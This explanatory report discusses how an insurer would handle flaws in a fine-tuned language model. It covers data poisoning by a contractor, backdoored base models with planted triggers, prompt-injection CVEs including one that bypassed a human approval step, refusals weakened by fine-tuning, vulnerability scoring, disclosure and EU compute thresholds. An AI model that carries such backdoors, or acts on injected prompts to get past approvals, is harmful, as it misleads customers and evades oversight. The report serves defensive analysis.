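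The insurer should roll back the model or add a filter on the first day, then retrain. These fixes do not help customers who have already given up a claim, so it should also search its logs for everyone who got the false answer and write to them.

The engineer can confirm that the website is fixed by reading the new code and retrying the tester's input. But retraining the model changes every number in the adapter, so the team has to repeat all its release tests, not just the question about water damage. Even if the model answers that question correctly 300 times in a row, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%.

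### Naming and scoring the flaw

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program assigns identifiers to publicly disclosed vulnerabilities so that everyone can refer to a flaw in the same way. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Flaws that engineers can fix independently should get separate identifiers.

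If the website's search function came from a package that other insurers also run, the flaw would qualify for an identifier, and each insurer could look up whether its version was affected. The June adapter would not qualify, because the rules advise against identifiers for products that were never public. A private database script would not qualify either, since the rules forbid assigners to decide on the type of technology alone.

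A backdoored base model on a public hub is a harder case, because assigners may treat a product that someone has made malicious as a vulnerability but don't have to. They would also have to count the flaws. Lee and colleagues, for example, planted three kinds of behaviour in one model. If an assigner can't tell whether engineers could fix them separately, the rules call for a single identifier.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that membership inference, jailbreaks and similar attacks work against machine learning in general, so an identifier for one model doesn't show anyone what to fix. On this view, the flaw is usually in the application that exposed the model or the software that loaded it. NVIDIA allows one exception, a backdoor deliberately planted in a specific weight file. NVIDIA supplies AI software and models itself, but its argument is good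 for the attacks it covers. It doesn't cover lost refusals. If one published version of a model refuses far fewer harmful requests than the last, an identifier would give its users specific, useful information.

The CVE Program has been slow to decide which AI cases deserve an identifier. Its AI working group surveyed members on the question and got "surprisingly mixed results" (CVE Program, 2025). By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook, and the *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record its view that most issues arise in applications, not models. An earlier proposal, *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024), would have created separate "AI-CVE" identifiers and special authorities to issue them.

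Prompt injection flaws in specific products already receive ordinary vulnerability identifiers. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists a flaw in GitLab, a platform for software projects, that let an attacker use prompt injection to read a private issue. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists one from August 2026 in a set of Amazon agent tools, where a crafted prompt could get past a human approval step and run code. Both records list the fixed versions. Under the CVE rules, products that misuse a shared function get separate identifiers if the function can be used securely, and otherwise share one. Giving GitLab and Amazon their own identifiers fits the view that developers can build safe products around a model that an attacker can fool.

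Severity is harder to express. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores a flaw from 0 to 10 based on how an attacker reaches it and what they gain. The website's flaw scores 8.7 under CVSS 4.0 because an attacker can reach it over the internet, without a login or anyone's help, and can read confidential records but not change them.

To score the poisoned assistant under CVSS, the scorer first has to decide whether the attack is the contractor's editing or the customer's question. The editing required a login and is already finished, while the customer's question involves no attacker. CVSS also has no field for recording that an answer is wrong in 46 of 50 attempts.

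OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), whose version 0.8 came out in March 2026, adds factors for software agents to CVSS 4.0. The summary page *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* says these include how independently an agent acts and how many tools it can use. It also criticises CVSS for treating a vulnerability as a fixed property of code, which is a little unfair because CVSS has optional measures for a user's own environment. Ken Huang, who introduced AIVSS, calls it a complement to CVSS in *Decoding the Future of AI Security*. AIVSS should help the insurer score an injection that reaches the refund tool, but it seems less suited to the contractor's attack, which uses no tool and does its damage through what customers believe.

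| Stage | SQL injection in the website | Poisoned answer in the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Locate | One line of code | 100 edits in the archive, with effects across 44 million numbers |
| Reproduce | One input, same result each time | Exact files and settings, many attempts |
| Name | A CVE identifier if the product is public | None for a private adapter; possible for a public backdoored model |
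| Score | CVSS | No settled method |
| Repair | Change a few lines | Retrain without the suspect edits |
| Prove | Read the code and retry the input | Repeat all release tests; a small error rate may remain |

### Telling the people who can fix it

In conventional coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to the supplier, and both publish it only once the supplier has prepared a patch. Participants in a workshop described in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) doubted that this works for flaws nobody can patch. Suppose the insurer discovers a backdoor in its downloaded base model. The publisher can withdraw the file, but thousands of copies may already be in use. Publishing the trigger would help the owners of those copies test for the backdoor, but it would also tell attackers what to type. A reasonable compromise is to publish the file's fingerprint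 and a warning at once, and to give the trigger only to people who need it for testing.

Many companies aren't ready to receive reports of model flaws. Piao, Li and Woods examined 264 AI vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) and found that 64% had a disclosure channel of any kind and 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities. They also found that disclosure policies concentrate on technical flaws, while most real AI incidents concern harmful content. A customer who reports that a model gave her a wrong answer about her insurance cover might well be told that her complaint is out of scope.

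Longpre and other researchers proposed three remedies in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025): standard flaw reports with rules for researchers, disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a shared way to send reports to every affected company.

FLARE-AI is an attempt to build that last part. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms have between 7 and 53 fields. Only three accept anonymous reports. Most collect little about the model beyond its name, although a developer also needs to know the version and how the reporter accessed it. FLARE-AI's form has six required fields and up to 30 in all. It covers whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could misuse it, then produces a machine-readable report that the reporter can send to several organisations at once.

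Its definition of a flaw includes conditions that allow undesirable effects without any malicious intent, so it covers accidentally weakened refusals, which fit badly into most lists of attacks. But Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or quicker repairs, and they leave flaws that spread through fine-tuning to future work. The last omission matters to the insurer because the people it would most need to warn about a bad base model are others who have fine-tuned that model.

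### Who answers for what

In a hosted service, each party is responsible for roughly what it controls. Zhou and colleagues assign responsibility for the model, the serving software and the access interface to the provider, and responsibility for assembling the prompt to the application developer. When the insurer runs everything itself, it also takes on most of the provider's responsibilities.

| Role | In the insurer's case | What it should answer for |
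|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The publisher of the base model | Flaws in the original weights; warning users about them |
| Fine-tuner | The insurer | The archive, the training settings and the behaviour of the tuned model |
| Host | The insurer, or a provider it pays | Access to the servers; separation of customers; running the agreed model |
| Deployer | The insurer | Prompts, documents, tool permissions, logs and corrections to customers |

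Responsibility is hard to assign when a flaw involves both the developer and the fine-tuner. In Gloaguen and colleagues' attack, the publisher plants the behaviour, but only someone who tests the tuned model can see it. The insurer could look for the source by repeating its training on a different base model. If the behaviour disappears, the original base model is the likely source, and the insurer has evidence to report. Meanwhile, the insurer still owes its customers a correction.

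An honest developer has a fair defence when fine-tuning on harmless data weakens its model's refusals, because it can't test every adapter that strangers will make. It could, however, publish how well the refusals held up in a few trial fine-tuning runs, which would let the insurer choose a base model whose refusals are harder to weaken.

Contracts, particularly those with a hosting provider, have to settle much of the rest. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations and found none that covers, from the customer's side, whether a provider runs the model the customer paid for.

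### What the standards and the EU threshold require

Europe has a finished standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223. It sets out 13 principles covering design, development, deployment, maintenance and disposal, and who is mainly responsible for each. One organisation can hold several roles, as the insurer does. National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to adopt the standard.

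The American equivalent is further behind. NIST is preparing "overlays", which adapt SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to particular uses of AI. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the project took that name in October 2026 to comply with an executive order. The project's most recent draft, from January 2026, is an annotated outline about predictive AI. The overlay the insurer needs, on adapting and using generative models, is still only a proposed use case.

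Until it appears, the insurer can use SP 800-218A, a 2024 profile that adds practices for generative AI to NIST's guidance on secure software development. NIST (2025) has suggested mapping the SP 800-53 controls to those practices, if resources allow. In May 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published guidance with American and foreign partners on training data, including its origin and malicious changes to it. This guidance is most relevant to the contractor.

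The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and someone who modifies such a model can become a provider. If the insurer also sells policies in Ireland, fine-tuning a model could make it a provider, but only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's guidelines (European Commission, 2025) include an annex on estimating compute, with one approach based on hardware and another on the model's architecture.

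The insurer's position is easy to work out from the earlier figures:

- The original training took 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations, above the 10²³ that the European Commission uses to identify a general-purpose model.
- A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³.
- The insurer's run takes at most 1.44 × 10¹⁸, about 167,000 times less than the threshold.

The number of weights appears in both calculations and cancels out, so only the amount of text matters. To cross the threshold, the insurer would have to train on five trillion tokens, or ten billion conversations of 500 tokens each. The law firm Freshfields explains that if the insurer neither knew nor could estimate the original compute, the threshold for a model without systemic risk would be a third of 10²³. The insurer's training would still use only about 1/23,000 of that amount.

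The threshold is a reasonable way to spare small companies a model developer's paperwork, but it is a poor guide to safety. Qi and colleagues undid most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples, which takes negligible compute. Staying below the threshold therefore doesn't show that an insurer's fine-tuning is harmless, and it doesn't remove the insurer's other legal duties towards its customers and their data.

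### How much of this is new

A sceptical security manager could say that most of this is ordinary work under new names, and that the insurer should limit who can edit the archive, update its serving software and keep logs, as it does for its payments system. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese et al., 2022) makes the best-known version of this argument, that researchers study attacks that need elaborate mathematics while real attackers use simple methods.

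Much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports them. The malicious models that ReversingLabs found in February 2025 relied on a long-known weakness of pickle files. Most of the exposed endpoints in Mysterium's scan lacked a basic check on who was connecting. GitLab and Amazon fixed their prompt injection flaws in new software versions, and neither record includes any report of exploitation.

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. About 1.57% concerned AI, and two-thirds of those were conventional flaws in the software that AI products depend on. These figures are weak evidence that model flaws are rare. Private adapters don't get CVE identifiers, and many assigners doubt that models should, so a count of CVEs would include few model flaws even if they were common.

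The argument is also weaker when applied to poisoning. The contractor only has to edit some text, because the insurer's training program computes the gradients. An attack can therefore be simple to carry out and still leave damage that conventional tools can't locate. However, the evidence for this comes from experiments such as Paxton-Fear's, not from known attacks on widely used open models.

So the sceptic is mostly right about how attackers get in, and the insurer should spend first on access control, patching and logs. Requiring a second person's approval would stop the contractor's edits in the archive just as it would in the payments system. But if an edit gets through, the insurer can restore an altered payment record from a backup, while restoring the archive doesn't repair the adapter.
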